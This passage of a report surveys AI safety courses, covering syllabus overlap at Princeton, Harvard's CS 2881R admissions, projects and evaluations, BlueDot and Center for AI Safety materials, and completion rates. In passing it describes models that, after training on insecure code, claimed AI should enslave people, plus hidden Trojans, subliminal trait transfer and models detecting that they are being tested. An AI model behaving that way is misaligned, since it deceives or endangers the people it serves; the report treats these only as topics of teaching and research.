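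That figure slightly overstates how different the courses are, because the lists have such different lengths. Even if Henderson had included all of Brown's readings, the overlap would have been only 40%. Dividing the number of shared readings by the length of the shorter list avoids this problem and gives 10%. By either measure, the two courses assigned mostly different readings, though both have "alignment" in their titles.

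The five shared readings are well-known work on learning from people or on how a system can end up with the wrong goal. They include the 2017 paper on training systems with human preferences and the one on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Both papers are also on the earlier Princeton list and in Harvard University's *CS 2881R* (2025). Any instructor teaching human feedback would be likely to choose them, so their appearance on two lists is poor evidence that one instructor copied the other.

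Henderson's 2025 seminar at Princeton probably took some of its readings from Hazan's 2023 seminar there. Hazan sorted about 50 readings by topic, and 19 of them were also on Henderson's list, an overlap of about 12%. Brown's list contains only three of those 19, so fame is a less convincing explanation for the other 16. Four papers on training helpful assistants also appear in the same order in both Princeton courses. The last is about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it actually reached its answer. It is a slightly odd choice for a group about human feedback, and two people are unlikely to have put it in the same place independently.

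Still, the course's shared title and description are stronger evidence of inheritance than the readings. An explicit credit is even clearer evidence. TAISI (2025), which runs a reading fellowship in Toronto, tells participants that its curriculum is almost a copy of BlueDot's. Overlap in readings is most useful when there is no such credit, and obscure readings then deserve more weight than famous ones.

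Reading lists are also a poor guide to what students read. Henderson's list had 123 items, 32 of them for the week on interpretability, but most were suggestions from which students chose papers to debate. UMass students had to write a critique of nearly every assigned reading, usually two for each class. They may therefore have read more, even though their list was shorter.

### How quickly a syllabus ages

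The two Princeton lists also give a rough idea of how fast readings go out of date. About 17 months after Hazan's seminar began, 38% of his readings were still in use. If instructors kept dropping readings at that rate, half of any list would disappear in about a year.

Some of the loss reflects the new instructor's tastes rather than the age of the readings. All 13 of Hazan's readings on badly specified rewards, human feedback and machine ethics stayed on the syllabus, but only two of the ten on attacks and red teaming did. None of the ten on AI capabilities and scaling stayed, and Henderson didn't give that topic its own week. Papers that define a problem seem to last longer than papers on what current models can do or how well their defences work.

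Stanford's CS120 is a better test of how a syllabus ages because Lamparth taught it two years running. Stanford University (2024) lists 13 sessions that he taught himself, and nine of them came back in 2025 under the same or nearly the same title. He merged two lectures on interpretability into one. The guests changed much more. Of the five named in 2024, only Katz gave a guest lecture again, and the new guests included two people from OpenAI who spoke about AI and mental health. The nine repeated sessions may have changed more than their titles suggest, since slides can be updated under the same title.

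Niekum's course changed more over two years. UMass Amherst's *CS 690* (2024) was called Human-Centric Machine Learning, and he cancelled its one session titled "AI Safety and Alignment". By 2026 the course was named for alignment. Five of its 23 sessions that year covered subjects missing from the 2024 schedule, including interpretability, red teaming and deception. He had dropped sessions on subjects such as how best to teach a learning system.

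Niekum's assignments also became outdated. In 2024 his students could use tools such as ChatGPT only for background research. In 2026 they could use them for everything except short in-class quizzes, which he had added to check that students knew the material themselves. An instructor who reused the 2024 assignments today would have to decide how to deal with AI that can write both the critiques and the code.

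Reading groups can revise their syllabi even faster. In spring 2026, the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) had a week called "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory". By summer it had renamed that week "Trends & Timelines" and expanded the week on interpretability and evaluation with sessions on whether models can detect that they are being tested.

Syllabi can stay online long after they are out of date. *AI safety syllabus*, Leike's guide for undergraduates planning a degree in mathematics or computer science, now opens with links to newer material and a warning that the field has progressed substantially. Catalogues don't usually carry such warnings. UMass Amherst's entry for this autumn's course, *Computer Science 690S* (2026), has the new title but begins with almost exactly the same description as the 2024 course, which probably explains why it leaves out topics that Niekum taught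 this spring.

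## Who gets a seat: Harvard's course of 2025 and the limits of class size

Harvard's CS 2881R, which the computer scientist Boaz Barak first taught in autumn 2025, attracted far more people than it could hold. About a quarter of the 274 people who filled in an interest form took the course. It is unusually well documented, since Harvard's official evaluation, the students' projects and the staff's reflections are all public.

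### How Barak chose the class

Barak introduced the course in July 2025 in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*. He capped the class because he wanted real discussion and had limited computing power for students' experiments. Harvard students could apply, as could MIT students, who can register for Harvard courses. Applicants had to complete a "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture.

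The homework was to replicate a result on emergent misalignment, which occurs when training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly elsewhere too. In the original experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then produced claims, for instance, that AI should enslave people. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first class, explain that other researchers later reproduced the effect in very small models. That made it practical as homework. Barak offered to reimburse each applicant up to $40 for computing.

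The staff chose students by their homework scores, interest and background. Harvard (2025) listed 65 students in its official evaluation, while the head teaching assistant counted 69. The difference might come from MIT students or from people who left during the term. Either way, about one in four of the 274 people who had filled in the form got a place. The odds were probably better for those who did the homework, since some people likely lost interest when they saw it.

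Homework zero tested enthusiasm as well as skill, since anyone who spends part of the summer replicating an alignment paper with no guarantee of a place is probably already keen on the subject. Chooi was helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group, and Siwek had read a book on alignment that summer. Wang, a mathematics student at MIT, had started paying attention to AI safety after AI systems did well on competition problems. These three volunteers aren't a representative sample, and some of their classmates had more ordinary motives. In the evaluation, 14 students gave a departmental or degree requirement as a reason for enrolling, and 22 ticked "elective".

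The admissions process still produced a varied class. *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, which Barak wrote during the term, describes a mix of undergraduate and graduate students that included scientists, engineers and law students.

Harvard may have required more mathematics than the course needed. One student wrote afterwards that some Python was enough because the course encouraged students to use AI tools, and another wrote that it involved no "real math". Others thought that students needed research experience or a solid grounding in machine learning. If the first two were right, Barak could have admitted some students with weaker mathematics, who might have been less likely than those he did admit to enter the field without his course.

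### What the students did

The class met on 13 Thursdays for two and three-quarter hours each. Before class, students read papers on Perusall, a website where they could comment on the text and reply to one another, and Barak used their comments to see what had confused them. One student complained that the reading could run to more than 150 pages, and that people started to skim when it did.

Nearly every week, some students also presented a small experiment. In the first class, Valerio Pepe reversed the homework question and asked whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does. He told a small language model to follow four ethical principles and had it answer 6,000 questions about bioethics. He then trained the model on those answers and tested it on environmental policy. According to Chooi and colleagues, the model's alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4, and the confidence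 intervals didn't overlap.

The result is uncertain, partly because another copy of the same small model did the scoring. Pepe also found that training the model on its own answers to ordinary questions raised its score on a different test from 76.6 to about 88. Some of the improvement in the bioethics experiment may therefore have come from training the model on its own writing, whatever the subject. Barak liked these presentations partly because students also showed failed approaches, which researchers seldom do.

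The presentations were voluntary and earned no marks. For the midterm assignment, students reproduced one of five suggested papers and made a small change, such as trying the method on a different model. For the final project, they could either extend a replication or attempt new research. Most worked in groups of two to four, and everyone had to produce a poster and a paper of five to ten pages in the style of a machine learning conference.

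The website Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists the projects. Chooi and Wang worked with two classmates on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a hidden trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. For example, a model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers. Two other groups tried to identify an unknown model with as few questions as possible. Students also published 11 posts on an online forum, which gave them work that an employer or supervisor could look up.

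Replication suited the staff as well as the students. Reproducing a paper's main result takes effort, but a grader can check fairly quickly whether the new graph matches the old one. The required twist made it harder for students to pass by giving an AI coding tool the original program. Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious work in return. The head teaching assistant thought better tools might eventually make even this kind of assignment too easy.

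The course reimbursed computing costs of about $50 per group for the midterm project and up to $500 for the final one. With 69 students in groups of three, it could have paid at most about $12,650 for projects, but most groups used much less than their allowance. If all 274 people had done homework zero and claimed $40 each, screening applicants alone would have cost almost $11,000.

Staff time was harder to provide. Barak had four teaching fellows, or about one for every 16 students. Each group had to meet one of them to discuss its final project and write a one-page proposal. Most chose the head teaching assistant, who was the most committed to AI safety and had to limit each meeting to 30 minutes. The assistant also collected project ideas from other researchers and wrote a long list of suggestions, and students took about five projects from it.

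### How students rated it

Of the 65 students on Harvard's list, 44 (68%) answered at least part of the official evaluation and 35 (54%) rated the course overall. The scores below are out of five.

| | Answers | CS 2881R | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Course materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
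| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Usefulness of instructor's feedback | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

The overall score is good even allowing for the missing answers. The 30 students who did not reply would have had to average about 3.5, almost a full point lower than those who did, to bring it down to the department's mean. The comparison still favors the course somewhat, because Barak's students had competed to get in, and the department's mean probably includes courses that many students take only because they are required.

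Feedback was the main weakness. One student reported "barely any feedback", although another called the feedback thorough. Several wanted to know earlier what the projects would involve and how the staff would grade them. The final project began in early November and the paper was due on 3 December, so students had about a month for original research alongside their other courses. They also had to keep track of Slack, Perusall, Google Forms and a personal website. Better planning could fix most of this in a second year, but detailed comments on every paper would take more staff time whenever the course ran.

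The workload was lighter than the prerequisites suggest. Students reported spending an average of about five and a half hours a week on the course outside class. Of the 32 who rated its difficulty, five called it difficult and ten called it easy or very easy. Some asked for more projects or technical exercises, and one was surprised that the course was based mostly on reading after such a practical entry task.

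### What students said about their plans

Harvard also asked students whether the course had affected their plans for future study or work. Of the 32 who answered, nine chose "very much so", nine "quite a bit", eight "moderately", five "somewhat" and one "not at all". The 18 students who chose one of the two strongest answers were 56% of those who answered and 28% of the class.

Those answers don't show which way the students' plans changed. A student who found AI safety too speculative and chose to study databases instead could truthfully have answered "very much so".

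The written comments help, though far fewer people left them. One student said the course had "further strengthened my desire to work in AI safety research". Another now thought AI safety was the world's most important problem and wanted to work on it soon, and a third "might work in it". A student who had never been very worried about AI risk highly recommended the course but wasn't inspired to change research interests entirely. A student focused on AI capabilities had decided to keep up with safety research because it could make models better as well as safer. It is hard to tell whether the course will have reduced the danger if that student builds more powerful systems.

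The staff also sent out their own form, which 21 of the 69 students (30%) completed. According to the head teaching assistant, who used ChatGPT to summarise the replies, the course had increased some students' interest in research and confirmed an existing interest for others. Some didn't plan to work in the field but felt better able to discuss it. The summary gives no counts, so it doesn't show how many students were new to the idea of a safety career. No one had yet had to turn down another job or thesis topic to follow their plans.

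### The professor's other job

Barak works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, which gives him access to people and knowledge that most professors lack. The job may also give him an interest in how students see OpenAI and its competitors. He put a conflict-of-interest note on the course page and invited students with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the university. He added that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

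Harvard had an arrangement for such dual posts. Harvard SEAS's *Boaz Barak* gives his title as Catalyst Professor of Computer Science. Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), an article about another Catalyst Professor, Michael Brenner, who works with Google, says the role is meant to encourage collaboration between the university and the private sector.

During the term, Barak wrote that the potential conflict was obvious and that he wasn't yet sure how well he was handling it. He had tried to invite speakers with different views, but people at OpenAI were more likely to accept, and he had a better idea of which of them would suit a particular class. The course schedule and his post together name 11 outside speakers. Four were from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. The other three were from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and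 METR, research organisations outside the large AI companies.

The harshest criticism in the evaluation was that the course took current industry work on AI safety "as gospel". The student who wrote this considered much of that work speculative and wanted far more whole-class discussion that challenged it. The student also objected that Barak recorded almost every meeting and put it on YouTube, because they thought this would discourage people from saying anything controversial. The complaint appears nearly word for word under more than one question, so it probably came from one person.

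Other students agreed with parts of it. Respondents to the staff's survey expressed a fairly strong desire for more time to question guests, and a few felt that recording had discouraged frank debate. The course's published policy allowed outside speakers, but not students, to ask not to appear on video. But 27 of the 29 students who answered Harvard's question about controversial topics said they felt comfortable expressing their views. Both groups could be right, since a student may feel free to disagree with a guest and still not get a turn to speak.

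Eight of the 11 speakers worked for companies that build leading AI models, so replacing an OpenAI researcher with one from Anthropic would not fully answer the "gospel" complaint. Students who think the industry is approaching safety in the wrong way might learn more from a speaker who agrees with them. But several classmates praised the guest lectures because they wanted to hear how people inside the companies think.

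One online critic worried that courses so close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Barak spent a whole session on it, and his resource list included both arguments that it could lead to an explosion in capability and an essay called *The Case Against the Singularity*. Another reader thought the connection to OpenAI was acceptable as long as Barak made clear that many reasonable people consider it irresponsible to join a leading AI company.

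### The second run, in 2026

One of the first students doubted that anyone would teach the course again, but Barak brought it back in autumn 2026. Students write up the lectures, and Barak (2026) publishes their notes on his blog.

Outside speakers took part in at least four of the first six lectures in 2026, up from two in 2025. Nicholas Carlini, who had spoken about attacks on AI models in 2025, returned to discuss AI's cyber capabilities. Barak moved recursive self-improvement from the sixth lecture to the fourth and invited Daniel Kokotajlo and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, which students had discussed in the first week of the 2025 course.

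In 2026, the economics lecture moved from the ninth week to the fifth. Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, both known for their academic research, replaced OpenAI's chief economist, who had given it in 2025. The change of speakers partly answers the complaint about industry speakers, whether or not Barak had it in mind. He still publishes lecture videos, so the objection to recording still applies.

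The students who wrote the 2026 notes include second-year undergraduates and people taking a joint engineering and business degree. One of the second-years was already researching how well models resist jailbreaks, so the course still attracts at least some students who began safety work before enrolling.

### Seats and advisees

Few AI safety courses publish their enrolment. Harvard's class of 65 was almost twice the size of the 35-student course that Tan and colleagues taught in Tokyo. Harvard's course also had more staff than some comparable courses. Niekum's course at UMass Amherst had one teaching assistant in spring 2026, and UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) had two.

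Barak had 13 times as many students as a professor with five doctoral advisees, but by a rough estimate, the whole class spent less time on AI safety in one term than five full-time advisees would in a year. If students attended every class and spent another five and a half hours a week on the course for 13 weeks, each put in about 107 hours, or roughly 7,000 for the whole class. Five doctoral students who work 40 hours a week for 48 weeks put in 9,600 hours.

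The students also got much less individual attention than a doctoral student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week, or 48 hours a year. Each Harvard project group, usually two to four people, had one compulsory half-hour meeting, and students could also attend office hours. Barak's office hours led to long conversations about the future of AI, but he could not have had those with every student every week.

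A few hours of advice may be enough for many students. Someone deciding whether to apply for a safety fellowship might need only a good first project and honest feedback on it. In the evaluation, 23 of 30 respondents gave the course the top mark for pointing them towards a possible dissertation topic or research lab.

### What limits the number of seats

Classroom space is the most basic limit on class size. Brown University's *Enrollment for Fall 2026* (2026) warns that a classroom shortage will force the university to cap every course in the 2026–27 academic year. Brown's computer science department also lowers the caps during early registration to keep places for new graduate students. Even a popular new safety elective has to compete with other courses for space.

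A class becomes too big for discussion before it becomes too big for the room. If Barak had given a whole class over to discussion, each of the 65 students would have had about two and a half minutes to speak. The student who wanted more debate said the group tables made discussion even harder, because people couldn't see much of the rest of the class. Barak could have taught more students in a lecture hall or had better discussions with fewer, and a class of 65 was a compromise between the two.

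Computing costs are easier to handle because outsiders are willing to cover them. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave UC San Diego's students access to Tinker, its model-training tool, for homework and projects. The university tells students that sponsors have no influence on content or grades. At Harvard, one student mentioned OpenAI credits as well as the reimbursements. A funder has also offered to help with administrative costs at universities that want to run a version of the Harvard course.

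Instructors and teaching assistants are much harder to find, especially if students do research. Someone has to judge whether a project is feasible in a month, notice when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion and explain why. A teaching assistant from another branch of machine learning can help with the code, but may not know which questions in AI safety are worth asking. The head teaching assistant at Harvard expected later versions of the course to take less work, since the staff would not have to create the assignments again. The staff would still have to read and comment on every new project.

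A course can be much larger if it relies mainly on lectures. Stanford's CS 153, Frontier Systems, had room for 500 students in 2026 and still had a waiting list, according to The Stanford Daily. The course is more about the AI industry than AI safety, with guest speakers such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Its lead instructors, Anjney Midha and Michael Abbott, want to prepare students for rapid change in AI and help them think about their careers. They also post all the lectures on YouTube, where the first had more than 230,000 views.

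CS 153 began as Security at Scale, a course about security work at companies such as Roblox and Reddit, and later moved to frontier AI. Its popularity therefore shows that many students want to hear from the people building AI, but not how many of them would choose a course on preventing harm from it. Harvard's 274 expressions of interest are better evidence of demand for such a course, even if celebrity guests and an instructor from OpenAI were part of the attraction. About 200 of the people who expressed interest did not get a place, and their later careers could be compared with those of the students who did.

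Teaching the Harvard version of the course to 500 students would require about 31 teaching fellows at the same ratio of staff to students. Groups of three would produce about 167 final papers and need more than 80 hours of compulsory project meetings. If every group used its full allowance for both projects, computing would cost about $92,000. A large university or a donor could probably pay that, but it would be much harder to find 31 teaching fellows who know AI safety well enough to supervise research. Even with only four teaching fellows at Harvard, most groups went to the same one.

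## Open courses and textbooks, and how many people finish them

About 200 of the people who filled in Harvard's interest form didn't get a place on the course, but they could still watch the lectures on YouTube. Recorded lectures, reading lists and free textbooks have no limit on places, and serving another thousand readers costs almost nothing. But it's also easy to quit, so a large audience may include few who learn much.

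Beginners had little to choose from in 2016. In his guide that year, Leike mostly recommended chapters from ordinary textbooks on machine learning, statistics, game theory and logic. For open problems in safety, he pointed readers to four papers. He advised doctoral students to build expertise in their own area first and then turn to AI safety, perhaps in their last year or two.

### How a Cambridge reading group became BlueDot Impact

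AGI Safety Fundamentals grew out of a weekly discussion group in Cambridge, where members talked about a paper or blog post on AI safety. Newcomers without the background couldn't follow and stopped coming, and the experienced members had to keep explaining the same ideas. In late 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to write a curriculum that beginners could work through in order. He and another researcher tried it out in early 2021 on ten people who led AI safety groups around the world. The local effective altruism group opened a second round to applicants that summer. Its main organiser expected about 50 applications and got more than 250.

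In a later version, Ngo put participants with similar backgrounds into groups of four to six. Each group met a facilitator for an hour and a half a week, after about two hours of preparation. They spent the first three weeks on what AGI is, how it might end up with the wrong goals and how that could lead to catastrophe. They then read about possible remedies, such as interpretability, and finished with a project of their own. Participants needed to know some statistics but no machine learning. Ngo sometimes assigned a blog post about a paper instead of the paper.

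Jamie Bernardi, who began running the courses in 2021, had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and wanted newcomers to have a faster way in. He and his colleagues had also been running a course on alternative proteins, and in August 2022 they founded BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation so that they could concentrate on courses alone.

BlueDot has changed the format several times since then. In late 2024, its AI Safety Fundamentals *AI Alignment Course* took about 60 hours over 12 weeks, including a four-week project. Most newcomers now start with *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on where AI development is heading and how people might steer it, which they can take over five days or five weeks. BlueDot now offers the technical course and the project as separate 30-hour courses, so a student who wants roughly what the 2024 course provided has to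 finish both.

### Lectures and assignments for machine learning students

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, spent eight months developing Introduction to ML (machine learning) Safety, a course that came out in 2022. *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* lists three gaps that he and his colleagues wanted to fill. Nobody had made a course on experimental safety research. Nobody had packaged the subject as a standard university course, with lectures, readings and assignments, so that a department could teach it. And most existing materials assumed that readers were already unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's future.

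After reviewing deep learning, students learn to break a risk into parts, as safety engineers do:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hendrycks organised most of the course around the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability. On a wet floor, the hazard is the slippery surface, exposure depends on how many people walk across it, and vulnerability is how badly a fall would hurt them. Alignment research should reduce the hazard, monitoring should reduce exposure by helping people spot a dangerous situation early, and robustness should reduce vulnerability. A fourth area, systemic safety, covers the world around the model, including using machine learning to defend computer networks.

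The assignments require programming as well as written answers. In one, students look for Trojans, behaviours that an attacker has hidden in a model and that only particular inputs trigger. The Center for AI Safety later ran an eight-week version with discussion groups and compulsory homework, and offered $500 to eligible students who finished it. Applicants needed a solid background in deep learning, so the course had quite a different audience from Ngo's.

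### Two textbooks, and what is still current

Hendrycks then wrote a book for people without that background. Taylor & Francis published *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in December 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). The book covers loss of control, malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement, in which people come to depend too heavily on AI. It uses ideas from older fields, such as safety engineering and game theory. The accompanying *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* (2024) had nine weeks of small-group meetings and four weeks for a project. It attracted 240 participants in 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* (2025) announced another round for the following spring.

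The other main textbook is the AI Safety Atlas from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. CeSIA promotes it to people who run courses as well as to individual readers.

In February 2026, BlueDot Impact was running four courses, on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Ngo's original document is now labelled "archived" and directs readers to a 2023 version, which is also out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* was still free to read online in August 2026, and there is also an audiobook.

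It is less clear whether anyone still updates Introduction to ML Safety. The Center for AI Safety spent 2024 and early 2025 promoting the textbook course instead. The original lectures predate ChatGPT and take many of their examples from image classifiers, so a lecturer using them today would have to add a lot about language models. CeSIA's usage figures for the Atlas run only to mid-2025, so they are good evidence that people were using the book then, but not that it is up to date now.

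### The dispute over existential risk

In the first few weeks of Ngo's course, participants read arguments for existential risk, including a chapter by Bostrom on why systems with very different goals might all seek power. Hendrycks mentioned possible existential hazards in his opening lecture, but spent the next five sections on technical and safety-engineering topics and saved the main arguments for the last section. In the final assignment, he encouraged students to judge those arguments for themselves. He and his colleagues wanted to attract more machine learning researchers and thought they couldn't assume those researchers would be interested in existential risk.

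*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* (2022) is a critical review by an oil and gas engineer, who liked the safety engineering but often couldn't see how a technique would help prevent a catastrophe. Rotating pictures to make an image classifier more reliable, for example, seemed only distantly related to aligning AGI. The engineer had also hoped for a thorough explanation of how unsafe machine learning could threaten humanity, but found that the lectures on existential risk offered fairly superficial arguments and the opinions of famous people.

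Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, added replies to the review. He agreed that the image techniques might not carry over directly to other systems but thought researchers could still learn from them what robustness requires. When the engineer asked what cyberdefence had to do with alignment, Woodside answered that thieves could steal a model from a responsible developer and use it recklessly. He also pointed out that the section on existential risk was unfinished.

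Another reader of the review defended putting little emphasis on existential risk, arguing that the course was for people already worried about it and for people interested only in the technical content. The reader thought a heavy emphasis on extinction might drive away the second group, or make them think they had to accept the arguments before working on the problems. They might also stop recommending the course, so fewer people would hear those arguments. The engineer replied that it might be better to cut the section than to keep it without engaging properly with the arguments.

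The two readers disagreed about machine learning researchers who doubt that AI is an existential risk, but neither had data on them. The engineer was taking part in an AI safety programme called Refine when the review came out, so their disappointment is weak evidence of how a sceptic would react. The other reader's prediction that sceptics would leave is plausible but untested.

BlueDot Impact's experience suggests that students can take a course focused on catastrophic risks without understanding why those risks matter. AI Safety Fundamentals told applicants that its alignment course was mainly about catastrophic risks from future AI. Yet when BlueDot reviewed the round that began in June 2024, some facilitators thought the course hadn't made this focus clear enough. Staff found that participants commonly did not understand the impact of catastrophic risks. They attributed much of this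 to the second session, "What is AI alignment?", which also had the lowest-rated readings.

Ngo's approach changed some people's minds. In a survey of the summer 2021 participants, 42% of respondents said they had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% had become less concerned and 49% hadn't changed their view. But only about half the participants answered, and all the participants had chosen to spend their summer reading about AI safety. A lecturer could get better evidence by teaching the arguments to one class in the first week and to another in the last, then comparing how many students in each dropped out and how many wanted to continue.

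Until someone does that, Hendrycks's order seems reasonable for a computer science elective, provided the last section contains real arguments. The engineer was right about the quotations from famous people. They could put off a sceptic as much as an argument would, without giving that person anything to evaluate.

### How many people start, and how many finish

People who make open materials often report their reach as a single large number, which can cover very different things: opening a page or video, studying the material alone, finishing a facilitated group, and learning from someone else who teaches the material.

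Page and video views are the easiest to count and the least informative. Far less is known about people who study alone. CeSIA mentions independent readers in Moscow, Brazil and Canada but gives no total. People who say they completed a course by themselves can also mean different things by "completed". The engineer who reviewed Introduction to ML Safety had watched the videos and browsed the review questions, which is much less than a university would require for credit.

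Facilitated groups have much better records. In summer 2021 the Cambridge organisers accepted 168 people, and about 120 of them (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. For its June 2024 course BlueDot published several measures, which give very different impressions of the same group:

| Measure, June 2024 course | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Attended session 8 | 67% |
| Submitted a project | 50% |
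| Submitted a project that judges rated as high-quality | 28% |

The fairest single estimate of BlueDot's completion rate is probably 50%, the share of participants in the June round who submitted the project required for a certificate. That share had risen from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and then to 50% in June, even though slightly fewer people attended session 8 in June than in March. BlueDot's staff had kept participants in the same group for the project, given them templates and asked them to set weekly goals. They thought these changes had helped but weren't certain. For the next round, BlueDot also required participants to attend at least six of the reading sessions to earn a certificate.

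Large online courses that anyone can join have much lower completion rates, typically about 5% to 15% of those who register. But part of BlueDot's advantage comes from selection, since its participants have to apply and commit to regular meetings, while someone can register for an open course in a minute and forget about it. The meetings probably help too. BlueDot's participants often said the group made them do the reading, and some cohorts fell apart when too few people turned up.

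BlueDot's overall totals don't distinguish between people who started a course and people who finished one. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 people trained in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, a total of 4,800. It puts the total by 2026 at more than 10,000, while the page for AGI Strategy gives both "10,000+ alumni" and 12,000 people trained. On any of these figures, more than half of the people BlueDot has trained took a course in 2025 or 2026. Many of them may have taken one of the 25-hour courses, which are less than half as long as the 2024 alignment course.

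The totals also include biosecurity students, and BlueDot doesn't define "trained". An older page, BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*, says that more than 2,000 people had "graduated" from the AI safety courses since 2022, which sounds stricter. To illustrate how much the definition matters, if half of the 12,000 had submitted a project, there would be 6,000 finishers by the 2024 standard. This is not an estimate, because not all of the shorter courses include a project.

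Other organisers publish even less about completion. The Center for AI Safety reported 240 participants in its 2024 textbook course but not how many earned a certificate, which required attending the reading phase and submitting a project. *Better Futures Fellowship*, a page from the group behind the AI Safety Collab programme, reports 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 rounds of various AI safety courses. If each person applied once, at least 42% of applicants took part, but these figures don't show what share finished.

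### From a view count to a number of finishers

The Center for AI Safety's course is also on YouTube as a single video, eight hours and 34 minutes long, on a channel with 10.8 million subscribers. A tracking site recorded 31,616 views, about 130 times the number of people in the 2024 textbook course, but a view may last only a few seconds.

Estimating how many people watched the whole video requires three assumptions. The first is the number of views per person, since someone who watches over several evenings may be counted more than once. The second is the share of viewers who meant to take the course and weren't just having a look. The third is the share of those serious starters who finished, for which the 5% to 15% typical of large online courses is a reasonable guide. The first two are guesses, with a wide range to allow for error.

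| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded views | 31,616 | 31,616 |
| Views per person | 2 | 1 |
| People who opened the video | 15,808 | 31,616 |
| Share who meant to take the course | 10% | 40% |
| People who started seriously | 1,581 | 12,646 |
| Share of serious starters who finished | 5% | 15% |
| **People who watched it all** | **79** | **1,897** |

The estimates differ by a factor of 24, so the view count alone is not much help. The largest source of uncertainty is how many people meant to take the course.

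The high estimate of 1,897 people looks too optimistic given the viewing time it implies. If that many people each watched all eight and a half hours, they would account for about 16,260 hours, or 31 minutes for each of the video's 31,616 views, even if nobody else watched any of it. Many viewers of a video this long probably leave much sooner. If the average view lasted ten minutes, at most about 615 people could have watched the whole video at normal speed. YouTube shows channel owners the average viewing time, so the owner could narrow the range considerably by publishing it.

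If half of the textbook course's 240 participants finished, as in BlueDot's June 2024 round, that would be 120 people, so even a few hundred people finishing the video would be a larger group. But those who finished the course would have spent around 50 or 60 hours on the subject, discussed it with others and completed a project. Someone who watched the whole video had less than nine hours of lectures and may not have tried any of the assignments.

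### Counting people who learn from borrowed materials

A textbook or curriculum can also reach students through people who teach from it. BlueDot lets student societies, workplaces and groups of friends run their own versions without asking permission, as long as they credit BlueDot and make clear who is running the course. For example, AISIG, a student group at the University of Groningen, reports in *Courses* that it taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students over two years before switching to the Center for AI Safety's textbook course in 2024–25.

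CeSIA has published a larger figure for the Atlas, more than 550 students a year in AI safety groups. This appears to combine 250 students a year from the ML4Good training programme with more than 300 from AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025. The annual figure would be too low if AI Safety Collab used the book again later that year. Otherwise, it would be about right for 2025 but might not be typical of other years.

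The same students probably appear in AI Safety Collab's own total of more than 1,000 participants, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Smaller groups are easier to miss, because BlueDot asks people who run their own versions of the course to email the number who completed it but doesn't require them to.

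## How a course passes from one university to another

BlueDot asks people who run their own versions of its course to credit it, so a reading group's curriculum is often easy to trace. University instructors have less reason to name their sources. A professor can take a colleague's reading list, replace a third of it and teach it under a new title, leaving little sign of where it came from except perhaps a few papers in an unusual order. Instructors may therefore adopt existing courses more often than the records show.

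A course can reach another university in at least four ways. An instructor may borrow a public syllabus, a teaching assistant or doctoral student may take the course to a new job, students may start a class and find a faculty sponsor, or a funder may pay a professor to develop one. Of these routes, only the grants have left many records.

### Borrowing a public syllabus

The closest thing to a documented case of a course borrowing from one at another university is a graduate course that Yevgeny Liokumovich, a professor at the University of Toronto, began teaching in September 2026. The web page for the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) links to lecture notes from three "similar courses": Grosse's at Toronto, Barak's at Harvard and Lionel Levine's at Cornell. Liokumovich doesn't say whether he used any of them to build his own.

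Levine's course has the same title as Liokumovich's, but two mathematicians could have chosen it independently. Shared topics such as human feedback and scalable oversight don't show borrowing either, since most instructors teach them. Liokumovich's week on mathematical models of agency is better evidence. It includes power-seeking and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, and resembles the half of Grosse's course on idealized AI systems, a subject most of the other syllabi barely touch. But Liokumovich also spends weeks on the geometry of a network's internal activity and on game theory between AI agents, which look like a mathematician's own choices. He probably read what others had done and then wrote a new course.

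Students at other universities can also take his course, so no second instructor is needed. He teaches in person and over Zoom, and the course has 60 places. It is free for students from universities that sponsor or are affiliated with the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. Other students pay 500 Canadian dollars. This may be the quickest option for a department that has nobody to teach the subject, though it isn't adoption, because the students are joining an existing course.

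Instructors also help one another informally. When Barak was planning the Harvard course, Hazan offered to share the lecture slides from his Princeton seminar. A few months earlier, in March 2025, Barak had been a guest speaker in Henderson's *AI Safety & Alignment* (2025), also at Princeton. Nicholas Carlini spoke there in April and at Harvard that autumn. An instructor can learn a lot about running a course from visits like these, but instructors rarely credit them on a syllabus.

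### Taking a course to a new job

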